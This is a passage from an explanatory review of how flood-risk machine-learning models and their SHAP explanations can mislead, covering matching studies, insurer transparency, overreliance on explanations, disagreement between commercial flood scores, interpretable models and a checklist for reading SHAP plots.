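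An owner can also change an input without changing the house. Fernandes Machado and Huang warn that policyholders who learn which answers lower their premium might simply change their answers. If an owner falsely reports that belongings are upstairs, the prediction falls as much as if the owner had moved them, but a flood would still do the same damage.

### Comparing similar households

Estimating the benefit of a precaution requires comparing households that took it with similar households that didn't. Hudson, Botzen and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of flood damage mitigation measures*, did this with surveys of German households after floods in 2002, 2005 and 2006. A simple comparison of the two groups mixes two things:

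observed difference in damage = effect of the precaution + selection bias

Selection bias is the difference that would exist even if nobody had taken the precaution. To reduce it, Hudson and colleagues estimated each household's chance of taking a precaution from its circumstances, such as the building's value, whether it had a cellar, and the depth and duration of the flood. They then matched each household that took the precaution with households that had a similar estimated chance but didn't take it. These are the average results of five ways of matching:

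| Precaution | Type of damage | Saving in a simple comparison | Saving after matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping only low-value items on floors at risk | Contents | €8,400 | €6,700 |
| Keeping only low-value items on floors at risk | Building | €22,000 | €14,400 |
| Using water-resistant or easily replaced fittings | Contents | €9,100 | €5,200 |
| Using water-resistant or easily replaced fittings | Building | €25,800 | €11,300 |
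| Water barriers, such as sandbags | Building | €15,500 | €8,600 |
| Stronger foundations or sealed cellar walls | Building | €13,900 | €3,000 (not statistically significant) |

The simple comparison more than doubled the apparent effect of fittings on building damage. Hudson and colleagues found that households without precautions had more often faced deeper or contaminated water, so worse flooding caused part of their extra damage. The Florida model could produce the same error because it doesn't include water depth.

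The German results don't test elevation, but they support the advice to move belongings upstairs, at least in the direction of the effect. They also count against finishing a basement in the usual way, because the households with lower losses had avoided putting valuable fixtures on floors at risk or had used materials that water doesn't ruin.

Matching can adjust only for differences that researchers have measured. For stronger foundations and sealed walls, the estimated saving in building damage ranged from about €1,000 to €5,200 depending on the matching method. Hudson and colleagues suggest that an important factor may be missing from that analysis. Each comparison also used only 55 to 93 matches.

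*Flood Vulnerability Models and Household Flood Damage Mitigation Measures* (Endendijk, Botzen and colleagues, 2023) also found from survey data that household precautions reduced damage by about 30% for buildings and 40% for contents. *Assessing effects of nature-based and other municipal adaptation measures* (Ooms, Endendijk and colleagues, 2025) reports those figures but cautions that surveys can usually establish only correlations.

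Ooms and colleagues used insurance claims instead, to study one Amsterdam neighbourhood where the city had renewed the sewers and added green space and water storage. They compared it with the neighbourhood next door:

effect = change in damage where the city did the work − change in damage next door

This removes any lasting difference between the two places and any change that affects both, such as a wet year. In data from 2007 onwards, insured damage on days with at least moderate rain was €1,375 lower than it would otherwise have been. The estimate rose to €5,648 with data from 2016 onwards, which allowed adjustments for house prices and other local characteristics. More than 95% of Dutch households with home insurance are covered for rain damage, so these claims leave out far fewer losses than NFIP claims do. However, the study covers only two neighbourhoods, and if something else changed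 in just one of them at the same time, the estimate would include its effect.

A Florida insurer could use the same approach for elevation. It would track houses before and after their owners raised them, compare them with similar houses that stayed at ground level, and include years without claims as well as years with losses. Outside researchers can't do this with the public claims file because it has no identifier that links one year's policy to the next.

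## Who relies on these explanations, and do they trust them too much?

Insurers, lenders, planners and home buyers already use estimates of flood risk, but most uses of the explanations are still proposals.

| User | Decision an explanation could inform | Documented use |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer | What premium to charge | Buys loss estimates from modelling firms |
| Regulator | Whether to approve a pricing model | Florida reviews flood models |
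| Lender | Whether a house is safe collateral | Banks use loss estimates |
| Planner | Where to restrict building or improve drainage | California's governor's office prefers one team's flood model |
| Buyer | Whether to buy, and at what price | Sees flood scores through listing sites |
| Owner | What to change, or whether to dispute a score | Can look up the factors behind a score |

*Model Risk in Physical Risk Models* (Amornsiripanitch, Biswas and Wylie, 2026) reports that banks and insurers widely use loss estimates from CoreLogic, while property websites and government agencies use those from its rival, First Street. Both firms mainly simulate disasters and the resulting damage. According to *From Explaining to Enabling*, research on explaining insurers' models has mostly served internal checks and communication with regulators. That paper's own advice for Florida policyholders is only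 a proposal.

NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, reports that the California governor's office and the utility Southern California Edison have adopted a flood-modelling method from university researchers as their preferred way to predict floods. NOAA's account doesn't mention any use of feature rankings. The zoning rules that Liu and Mostafavi base on FloodGenome are only a proposal.

Buyers may see a risk estimate and buy the home anyway. Realtor.com's *Climate Risk Isn't Stopping Home Buyers* (2026) found that shoppers in some of the most expensive US markets still considered high-risk homes over safer ones nearby. They may have doubted the estimates, or accepted them and wanted the homes despite the risk.

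### What insurers must explain

The EU's AI Act classifies AI for insurance pricing as high-risk only in life and health insurance, so a model that prices flood cover for homes falls outside that category. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, may still cover such a model, because Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Some lawyers read Recital 71, part of the law's preamble, as supporting a right to an explanation, but Fernandes Machado and Huang note that this reading is disputed. An insurer could argue that Article 22 doesn't apply because an employee took part in the decision, or because a higher home premium is not a significant enough effect.

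US states regulate private insurance, and their rules differ. Florida's is the only US government that regulates flood catastrophe models, according to *Validation and Comparison of U.S. Loss Estimates from Catastrophe Flood Models* (Dusseau, Zobel and Schwalm, 2026). A state commission reviews a model before insurers there can use it to set premiums. That review can find faults in the model, but it doesn't tell homeowners why their own premiums are high.

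Customers may get very little explanation in practice. For *Road testing transparency in car insurance premiums* (2026), the Australian financial regulator ASIC examined documents that eight car insurance brands had sent to 320 customers. None of the quotes or renewal notices explained the main factors behind the premium. Two brands gave no reason for a change in price, and the other six gave only general ones, such as rising costs.

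ASIC also commissioned a survey of 2,039 customers. Of those whose premium had risen, 53% couldn't recall receiving any reason, and only 11% recalled one specific to their car or circumstances. The review didn't cover home or flood insurance, so we can't tell from it whether those insurers explain premium increases better.

About 30% of customers contacted their insurer at renewal, and 31% of those got a lower premium without changing their cover. This suggests that explaining the risk model would not be enough to explain premiums, which depended partly on whether customers asked for a reduction. A SHAP chart of predicted losses would leave out the effect of negotiation, which takes place after the model has made its prediction.

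### Do explanations improve judgement?

Even specialists can misread explanations. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use SHAP and an inherently interpretable model to look for common machine learning problems, and surveyed 197 data scientists. They found that participants trusted the tools too much and misused them, and that few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

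Seeing how a model works can make its mistakes harder to notice. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested this with 3,800 people in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model using either two or eight features. Some could see how the model calculated its prediction; others saw only the result. People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output, but they didn't follow its advice more closely. People who saw a model's workings were worse at correcting its large errors, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

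In other experiments, explanations helped. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues ran five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI system that sometimes gave wrong answers. Explanations made people less likely to accept a wrong answer when the maze was hard to solve alone and the explanation was easy to check.

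Flood explanations rarely meet that second condition. A home buyer can't tell whether a SHAP value for elevation is right by looking at it, whereas a maze player can trace the suggested path and see that it runs into a wall. Waiting for a flood doesn't help much either. If a model gives a house a 1% chance of flooding each year, neither one flood nor ten dry years is enough to tell whether the model is right.

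People's trust in an algorithm depends on whether they see it make mistakes. Fernandes Machado and Huang cite experiments in which people became much less willing to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make one error. People who had not seen an error often relied on algorithms more than on human judgement. Flood model users seldom see a clear error, so they may be especially likely to trust the model too much.

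There appears to be no comparable experiment with flood managers, insurers or home buyers. A useful one would give some participants a flood estimate alone and others the same estimate with an explanation. It would include houses whose estimates are known to be badly wrong. Asking participants only whether they found the explanation helpful would measure their confidence rather than their judgement.

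Insurance prices give some indirect evidence that insurers trust a single estimate. Amornsiripanitch and colleagues studied about 9.5 million US home insurance policies and found that premiums were almost ten times as sensitive to CoreLogic's loss estimates as to First Street's. Insurers also didn't charge more where the two firms disagreed, although disagreement suggests that losses are harder to predict. These results cover wind and wildfire but not flooding, which standard home insurance excludes. They are also only correlations, and insurers may have good reasons to prefer CoreLogic.

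### Reasons written by a language model

A written explanation can be easier to read than a chart, but it may not describe how the model reached its answer. In *Training-free retrieval-augmented generation with reinforced reasoning for flood damage nowcasting*, Huang, Yin and colleagues used language models to estimate damage from Hurricane Harvey in Harris County, Texas. Their system rates 500-metre squares, not single properties. It gives the language model a short description of a square and up to three squares within a kilometre whose damage is already known. The model then rates the damage as low, medium or high and gives its reasons in about 200 words.

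The known squares also come with written reasons, but a language model wrote these after being given the correct answer. Its instructions required each text to include exactly one sentence beginning with "Despite" to address conflicting evidence, and to end by calling the given damage level reasonable. A passage may therefore seem to weigh the evidence carefully because the instructions required that form.

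Huang and colleagues used automatic measures to test the reasons language models gave for their ratings of 4,614 squares. One measure was whether the reasons supported the rating. GPT-4.1, the most accurate of the seven language models, scored 100% on this measure, but only 66.8% of its ratings were correct, compared with 71.4% for a boosted-tree model. GPT-4.1 therefore gave a wrong rating, with reasons that supported it, for about 1,530 squares.

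Another measure checked statements about individual features against the square's data and assumptions built into the instructions. For example, it checked whether a text called a low value high or treated a protective feature as dangerous. The average score was between 0.37 and 0.47, depending on the language model, so fewer than half of these statements passed. Texts that made no such statements counted as perfect, which could only raise the average. The automatic check may have misread some sentences, and someone would have to read a sample to find out how many.

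A rule could also lower a square's rating by one level if the text sounded uncertain or described only light damage. This happened for 1.8% to 5.1% of squares. The rule slightly improved overall scores for five of the seven language models and slightly worsened them for the other two, but with all seven, the system found fewer of the squares with high damage.

Adding nearby squares improved the predictions of every language model, but this doesn't show that the written reasons helped. The system also added the known damage levels, which could account for the whole improvement. Supplying the levels with and without the reasons would separate the two effects.

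Nobody tested whether flood experts agreed with the reasons or whether emergency managers made better decisions with them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that automatic scores can't replace expert review. They ran each language model only once, and newer models may do better. But a more fluent model could also make a wrong rating sound more convincing, so accuracy and persuasiveness need separate tests.

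### When flood scores disagree

First Street turns its estimates into scores from 1 to 10, which US property websites began to display after 2020. Zillow later stopped showing the numbers on its listings after California's largest property listing service objected, according to Claims Journal's *Florida Sues Climate Modeler First Street Over Home Risk Scores* (2026). Zillow (2025) says its listings still link to the scores and show official FEMA flood zones. Real Estate News (2025) reported that the listing service also asked other websites to remove predictive flood numbers and maps from its listings because they "may contain inaccuracies".

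An owner who thinks a score is wrong has few options. First Street says in *Disputing Property Scores* that it doesn't normally change scores on request. It makes exceptions for owners with certain FEMA documents about their property's flood zone or elevation, and for buildings less than a year old that are missing from its maps. It tells other owners to read about the factors behind their score.

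Reading those factors could help an owner spot a mistake, such as the wrong elevation. But if the elevation is right and the model overestimates how far a nearby creek spreads, a list of factors won't reveal the problem. First Street also says the score excludes personal flood protection measures, so some precautions an owner takes won't improve it.

Nebraska sued First Street in August 2026. The Nebraska Attorney General's *Complaint* alleges that First Street doesn't tell buyers that its predictions are much higher than past claims and other models suggest, and that it puts important details behind a paywall. Florida filed a similar suit in October. Both states say that inaccurate scores harm homeowners. Madison Condon, a law professor at Boston University, told Bloomberg that she too has concerns about First Street's marketing, but warned that such lawsuits could discourage companies from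 publishing climate risk data. She added that "scientific models can disagree without being willfully deceptive".

CoreLogic and First Street disagree a great deal about individual homes. Amornsiripanitch and colleagues compared their estimates for about 83 million US houses. The average yearly flood loss was 0.055% of a house's replacement cost in CoreLogic's data and 0.058% in First Street's, but the two estimates for the same house differed by an average of 0.090% of replacement cost. For a house that would cost $400,000 to rebuild, those figures correspond to yearly losses of $220 and $232, and a gap of $360.

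The gap between two firms' predictions can exceed the average loss that either predicts, because the firms place the risk at different houses. Suppose one model predicts a yearly loss of $400 for the first of two houses and nothing for the second, while another predicts the reverse. Both average $200, but they differ by $400 at each house. SHAP could divide each prediction exactly among its model's features, relative to that model's baseline. The owner of either house would then have two complete explanations, one for a $400 loss and one for no loss.

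Across the 83 million houses, the correlation between the two firms' flood estimates was only 0.20. It rose to 0.34 for census tract averages and 0.53 for county averages. The estimates therefore agree somewhat more on which counties are risky than on which houses are.

Comparing predictions with past claims can show whether a model's total is plausible. Dusseau and colleagues found that models used in NFIP pricing predicted average yearly losses of $1.80 per $1,000 of insurance cover, close to the $1.74 in claims from 1978 to 2024. The benchmark depends on the period, though, and is $2.37 for claims from 2000 onwards. A plausible total is also weak evidence that predictions for smaller areas are accurate. In some Florida ZIP codes, one model predicted almost no loss and another nearly $100 per $1,000.

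The same study supports part of Nebraska's case, because it found that First Street's national loss estimates were about twice as high as other models'. But the study used First Street data from 2020 and 2021. The comparison with CoreLogic used estimates from around 2024 and found similar averages. Whether First Street's estimates look too high therefore depends on the version and on the model they are compared with.

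Models can disagree about a property's location as well as its flood risk. Carrier Management (2025) describes a test by a UK industry group in which 13 companies rated the same 100 properties. Some companies found high flood risk where others found none. The organisers deliberately gave incomplete locations for 20 of the properties, and one model placed a well-known Boston store on a road in Atlanta. An explanation of that rating could have accurately described the wrong location.

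For a planner, such disagreements can determine which neighbourhood gets better drains. When researchers compared First Street's flood map of Los Angeles with their own, the two agreed on which properties were at risk only about a quarter of the time. The researchers' model included storm sewers and other local drainage, and it rated more of the county's dense, lower-income neighbourhoods as high risk. Brett Sanders, one of the researchers, told Smart Cities Dive that switching between such maps "could shift where the budget goes". Explaining each map could show the planner that drainage accounts for part of the difference, but choosing between them would require records of where water went in past storms.

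## How can an explanation be made more reliable?

Researchers can keep an opaque model and test the explanations that a post-hoc method such as SHAP produces, or they can build a model that people can read directly. Each test detects some artefacts and misses others. A readable model avoids some problems of post-hoc methods, but it learns from the same records and can repeat the errors in them.

### Adding features in steps

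A feature ranking from one finished model doesn't show whether a feature adds anything that the other features lack. Ford, Brunner and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable feature incorporation machine-learning framework for flood magnitude estimation*, examined this by adding features in steps. Using records from 1969 to 2021, they predicted the highest daily river flow in each winter flood, adjusted for catchment area, in 134 UK river catchments with little human influence. The results therefore describe river flow, not property damage.

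They used seven sets of features. Each of the first six keeps the earlier features and adds a new group:

1. latitude and longitude
2. the day's weather pattern, one of 30 types that the UK Met Office uses to classify air pressure over the UK and Europe
3. the weather patterns on the three days before
4. fixed characteristics of the catchment, such as its area, its aridity and how much of its flow comes from groundwater
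5. rainfall, temperature and potential evaporation on the day
6. total rainfall over the previous one to three days
7. a reduced set, without location, weather patterns or features that overlap strongly with others

Ford and colleagues trained a random forest on each set for the whole UK and for each of eight regions, 63 models in total. They trained on floods up to 2010 and tested on later ones.

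With location alone, the UK model explained 66% of the variation in flood size. With all six groups it explained 84%, and with the reduced set 83%. In most samples, the largest gains came from the weather on the day and the rain before it. Weather patterns brought little or no improvement in most samples.

A model given only a catchment's coordinates predicts the same size for every flood there, whatever the storm. The 66% therefore comes entirely from differences between catchments. In the reduced UK model, SHAP ranked aridity first, ahead of rainfall on the day and on the day before, but aridity is also fixed for each catchment. Ford and colleagues say it may capture regional differences that location captured in the earlier models, although its physical meaning is clearer. Its top rank reflects larger floods in wetter catchments, and aridity can't explain why one flood in a catchment was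 larger than another.

The rankings also differed between regions. Rainfall stayed near the top in several, but fixed characteristics such as area, elevation and the share of flow from groundwater ranked higher in southeast England and in central and eastern England. The central and eastern model explained only 33% of the variation with the reduced set, so its ranking comes from a model that misses most of what determines flood size there, probably including groundwater levels.

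In the article for EGU, Ford recommends comparing models as features are added instead of relying on one final ranking. However, the paper's SHAP charts cover only the reduced feature sets, so readers can compare feature importance between regions but not between steps.

The order in which groups are added also matters. A later group gets credit only for information that the earlier groups lack, so the gain from catchment characteristics may look small because location was added first. The finding that weather patterns add little is more convincing because they were added before rainfall.

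Weather patterns may still be relevant to flooding. One low-pressure pattern occurred on 19% of the flood days, more than any other. But every record in the data is a flood, so the models could learn only how large a flood would be, not which patterns make floods more likely.

### A test with known answers

Flood records can't show whether a SHAP value is correct, because nobody knows each feature's true contribution. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, therefore tested explanation methods on Lorenz-63, a simple model of a fluid heated from below. Three equations determine how its state changes:

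dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

Over time, the state traces two loops shaped like a butterfly's wings. A small change in the starting values hardly alters the path on the outer part of a loop, but near the centre it can send the path into the other loop.

Higgs and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the three values a short time ahead, and it explained 99.99% of their variation. They then used the equations, without the network, to calculate how much a small change in each starting value changes the forecast, which gave them a reference for methods that measure sensitivity. They built two more references in the same way, one for methods with a built-in zero point and one for methods such as SHAP that measure from a chosen baseline.

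Each type of method agreed well with the reference built for it. With one exception, the correlation between the sizes of the reported and reference effects was 0.86 to 0.99. Against references built for other types, the correlation fell to between 0.19 and 0.33. SHAP can therefore explain accurately why a prediction differs from a baseline but still poorly indicate what a small change would do. When Higgs and colleagues gave SHAP a baseline of nearby states instead of the average state, its results resembled the sensitivity map.

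The explanations matched their references worst on the outer loops, where the network's forecasts were best. Small errors don't grow much there, so a network can forecast well even if it has learned the wrong sensitivities. Similarly, a flood model could correctly predict no claims for thousands of hilltop houses without having learned how their foundations affect damage.

Higgs and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested whether operational models show the same pattern. They tested a neural network rather than the tree models common in flood research. Lorenz-63 is also an easy case, with three inputs, exact equations and no missing records. A method that does well in their test could still mislead when applied to insurance claims.

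### Checks for a flood model

Flood researchers have no exact equations for damage, but they can use several partial checks.

| Check | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a random or shuffled feature | Importance that arises by chance | Proxies, because they do predict the label |
| Replacing a feature with the place's name | Features that mainly identify a place | Faults in the label |
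| Fitting the model within one city | Features that stand in for the city | Proxies for neighbourhoods |
| Testing on separate areas or storms | Patterns that hold only where or when the training data come from | Gaps that affect all the records, such as uninsured houses |
| Training many times | Ranks that depend on chance | Biases that all the models share |
| Comparing with a physics-based model | Responses that contradict how water moves | Effects of insurance and reporting |

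A random feature can serve as a baseline because it contains no information about floods. Bowers and colleagues used a column of random numbers in their California models. The Boruta method instead makes a shuffled copy of every feature and keeps only the features that consistently rank above the copies. This comparison is fairer for tree models, which tend to favour features with many different values, because each copy has the same values as the original.

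Vapour pressure in FloodGenome would probably pass either test, since it helps the model tell cities apart. Replacing a feature with the place's name is a better way to check whether the model uses the feature like this. *Accurate Hydrologic Modeling Using Less Information* (2019) tried this with a neural network that predicts river flow. Without descriptions of the catchments, the network's median score was 0.59, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Adding real descriptions raised the score to 0.73, and using a label that the network learned for each site instead raised it by the same amount. The gain from the descriptions therefore doesn't show that the network learned how they affect river flow.

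In *Towards Learning Universal, Regional, and Local Hydrological Behaviors* (2019), researchers added noise to catchment descriptions to see whether a network was just remembering each site. Its accuracy fell gradually as the noise increased, which they took as a sign that it wasn't. But accuracy might also fall gradually if the network used the descriptions only to identify sites, because more noise would make it confuse more of them. Predicting at new sites is a harder test. In *Are deep learning models in hydrology entity aware?* (2025), Heudorfer, Gupta and Loritz found that a model's ability to generalise came more from weather data than from fixed descriptions of the land.

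Flood researchers could also train the model with an invented feature that varies smoothly from place to place, as average rainfall does, but has no connection to flooding. If this feature received a large SHAP value, the model would probably be using it to identify parts of the study area, and could be using the real rainfall map in the same way. An ordinary shuffled feature wouldn't reveal this, because it gives neighbouring houses unrelated values and so can't identify a location.

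Fitting a model within one city removes differences between cities, but it removes real effects of climate along with the false ones. It can also lower the accuracy score for purely arithmetical reasons. The share of variation that a model explains is

R² = 1 − average squared error / variance of the outcome

An average squared error of 4 gives an R² of 0.80 if the outcome has a variance of 20 across several cities, but only 0.50 if the variance within one city is 8. In the UK study, the national model had a higher overall score than any regional model, but the regional models did better in 45% of catchments. A lower score for a single-city model therefore does not by itself show that the combined model was better in that city.

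Testing on separate areas and testing on separate storms detect different problems. Ford and colleagues kept later years for testing, but their training data include the same catchments, so their test can't detect features that only identify a catchment. Kawakami and colleagues tested DELUGE, their network for predicting insurance claims, both ways. Its PR-AUC was 0.243 on separate areas and 0.237 on later years. When they weighted claims by dollar value, the score was 0.594 on separate areas but only 0.370 on later years. Hurricane Harvey caused $5.8 billion of the damage in the four training years, compared with $2.0 billion for the other three years combined, and the test years had no storm like it.

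Repeated training, as in DASH, is most informative when researchers also change the records. Leaving out a different storm each time would show whether one disaster determines the ranking.

Researchers can check a learned model against physics by making the same change in the model and in a hydraulic simulation. If only the simulation shows effects downstream, the learned model is missing the connection between the changed area and places downstream. This would happen with a change in paving in FloodGenome.

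Weather researchers already compare learned models with physics-based ones. Higgs and colleagues describe a study of the storm Xynthia in which analyses of a learned model and a physics-based one both traced the storm's growth to the same narrow band of moist air. In another study, the learned weather model GraphCast overestimated the effect of moisture about tenfold. Its sensitivities were calculated exactly, so the error came from the model, not the explanation. In flood research, a disagreement could also come from an error in the simulation, such as an incorrect map of storm drains.

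### The argument for readable models

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urged researchers to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones after the fact. A post-hoc explanation is separate from the model and can be wrong or leave out something important, whereas an interpretable model's calculation is itself the explanation. Rudin also disputes the common assumption that interpretable models have to be less accurate.

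SHAP values add up to the exact total, but they don't reveal how the prediction would change if an input changed, as the example of the house near a channel showed. Someone who could read the whole model would also see how it would change.

The main argument for post-hoc methods is that they let users keep the most accurate model. An insurer that switched to a more readable but less accurate model might charge more households the wrong premium. Many users also can't choose their model. For example, a bank that buys loss estimates from a modelling firm can't rebuild the firm's model. Higgs and colleagues add that researchers can quickly apply post-hoc tests to new models. The case for post-hoc methods therefore depends partly on how much accuracy a readable model gives up.

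In river forecasting, an interpretable model can lose very little accuracy. *From hydrological laws to catchment models* (Xia, 2026) presents a model that tracks water moving between stores such as soil and snow. It must conserve water and let it flow only from higher to lower potential. Xia used AI agents to help refine the model, which has 35 parameters per catchment and no neural network in its daily calculations.

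Across 602 British catchments, the model's median Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency was 0.863, compared with 0.869 and 0.862 for two neural networks. This score is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one no better than always predicting the river's average flow. In 505 drier Australian catchments not used to develop the model, its median score was 0.778, compared with 0.762 and 0.753 for the networks. Averaging three networks still gave slightly better results than averaging Xia's models.

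Property damage may be harder to model this way. Conservation of mass rules out many wrong models of river flow, but no comparable law determines who buys insurance or how much a repair costs.

### Additive models

Additive models are readable because they give each feature its own curve and add up the results:

g(expected outcome) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Here β₀ is a constant, each f is one feature's curve, and g converts the outcome to a suitable scale, such as log-odds. For a flood model, a reader could look up a house's elevation on one curve and its age on another, then add the two values. The same curves apply to every house and don't depend on a choice between marginal and conditional SHAP.

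*InterpretML* (2019) introduced a modern version called the explainable boosting machine. It builds the curves from small boosted trees, fitting one feature at a time in rotation, which makes it less likely to assign most of an effect to only one of two similar features. But when elevation and HAND are nearly identical, the data still can't determine how much of the effect belongs on each curve.

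A purely additive model also can't represent interactions. In the earlier example, the best additive fit gets the damage ratio wrong by 0.05 for all four types of house. It predicts 0.45 instead of 0.50 for houses on low ground near a channel. Adding a term for the pair of features would correct all four predictions. Explainable boosting machines can include some pairs, but each added pair makes the model harder to read.

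Evidence is mixed on whether explainable boosting machines are as accurate as less readable models. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes them as comparable to XGBoost and random forests. But XGBoost was more accurate in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026), a study of ground that slides sideways during earthquakes. The explainable boosting machine in that study did make one of its own errors visible. Its curve for groundwater depth partly contradicted the physical expectation that shallow groundwater increases the danger by saturating more of the soil.

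Researchers can then correct the curve by hand. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025) describes such editing for a model that detects towering storm clouds in satellite images. In a flood model, editing could remove a false pattern, but it could also hide a fault in the records. If predicted damage fell as water got deeper, the cause might be missing claims from the worst-hit houses. Correcting the curve would make the model look reasonable without recovering those claims, so researchers should publish the original curve as well.

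### DELUGE's readable modules

Kawakami and colleagues built the readable part of DELUGE from two modules whose settings vary from place to place. This part processes rain, soil moisture and snow.

The Value Modulator determines how much different amounts of rain or soil moisture matter. It rescales each weather variable using 16 straight segments that always rise. If the lower half of the rainfall range at one place takes up 10% of the new scale and the upper half takes up 90%, an extra millimetre counts nine times as much in the upper half.

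The Temporal Modulator determines how long the weather continues to matter. It covers 48 hours and uses a curve that hydrologists often apply to the flow of rivers after rain:

weight of the weather τ hours ago ∝ τ^(p/θ) × e^(−τ/θ)

Here p is the number of hours until the effect peaks, and θ controls how slowly it fades. If both are three hours, rain from 12 hours ago counts about a fifth as much as rain from three hours ago. For rainfall, the module combines two of these curves, so it can represent both a fast and a slow response at the same place.

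A small neural network chooses the settings for each place from terrain data and AlphaEarth, a Google dataset that summarises each 10-metre square of land in 64 numbers. Kawakami and colleagues compared this design with several alternatives on separate test areas:

| Model | PR-AUC | PR-AUC weighted by claim value |
|---|---|---|
| DELUGE | 0.243 | 0.594 |
| DELUGE with an opaque Transformer for the weather | 0.250 | 0.574 |
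| DELUGE with the same learned settings everywhere | 0.217 | 0.528 |
| LightGBM | 0.228 | 0.538 |

The Transformer, a common neural network design, had a PR-AUC 0.007 higher than DELUGE's, but its score varied by about 0.03 between test splits, so the lead is too small to show that it was better. The readable modules therefore caused little or no measurable loss of accuracy. DELUGE's lead over LightGBM is harder to interpret, because LightGBM received daily rainfall totals and maximums while DELUGE received hourly data.

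Kawakami and colleagues then grouped places by their learned settings, without using their locations, and found four types of response:

| Type of place | Response to rain | Response to soil moisture |
|---|---|---|
| Dense urban areas | Very short, with more weight on lower rainfall | Fairly recent, with more weight on wet soil |
| Inland suburbs | Moderate reliance on recent rain | Similar to urban areas |
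| Gulf Coast suburbs | Longer | Longer and more spread out |
| Areas facing water | Longest | Most spread out, with similar weight on wet and drier soil |

In all four types, the most recent rain had the greatest weight, and soil moisture mattered most about 7 to 15 hours earlier. The urban pattern makes physical sense because pavement sheds water quickly. Kawakami and colleagues suggest that a high water table could explain why areas facing water can flood before the top layer of soil is saturated.

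The researchers point out that the match with geography is unsurprising, since the modules receive detailed information about each place. The physical interpretation is more useful evidence, but they developed it after seeing the groups. Asking hydrologists to predict the response times beforehand would be a stronger test.

DELUGE's settings don't explain single predictions. SHAP could partly explain them, but it would again require choosing a baseline and would bring the other problems of post-hoc explanations. People also can't interpret AlphaEarth's 64 numbers, so they can't fully trace why one suburb has a longer response than another.

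Faults in the labels also affect the settings. Kawakami and colleagues corrected the claim dates in a way that favours days with intense bursts of rain, which may have made the learned responses look shorter than they are. Retraining the network on the original dates and comparing the response times would show how large this effect is.

The urban response is easy to read, but it comes from dense urban areas, where DELUGE improves least on guessing. Its PR-AUC there was 42 times what guessing would achieve, compared with 83 to 132 times in other kinds of area. Kawakami and colleagues attribute this to unreported damage and drainage details too small for the model's grid.

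### A checklist for a SHAP plot

Someone who receives a SHAP plot of flood risk can work through these questions in order, because later checks can't correct a bad label.

1. What does the label measure? A plot about whether people filed claims can't show what makes damage severe.
2. Which places are missing from the records, and how did the researchers choose the places that "did not flood"? Check too whether any feature helped define the label.
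3. What is the comparison group, and what are the units? A feature that every house in the group shares gets no credit, and a value in log-odds is not a change in percentage points.
4. Did the model work in areas and storms outside its training data? If not, the ranking may describe only the places and floods it learned from.
5. How well would the place's name alone predict the label? If it does nearly as well as the full model, suspect any top feature that differs mainly between places.
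6. Does the ranking survive retraining? Treat closely related features, such as elevation and HAND, as one group unless repeated models consistently separate them.
7. Do the main effects run in the direction that a flood simulation shows, or that someone wrote down before seeing the plot?
8. Is the plot meant to justify changing something? If so, look for a study that compared similar houses or districts with and without that change.
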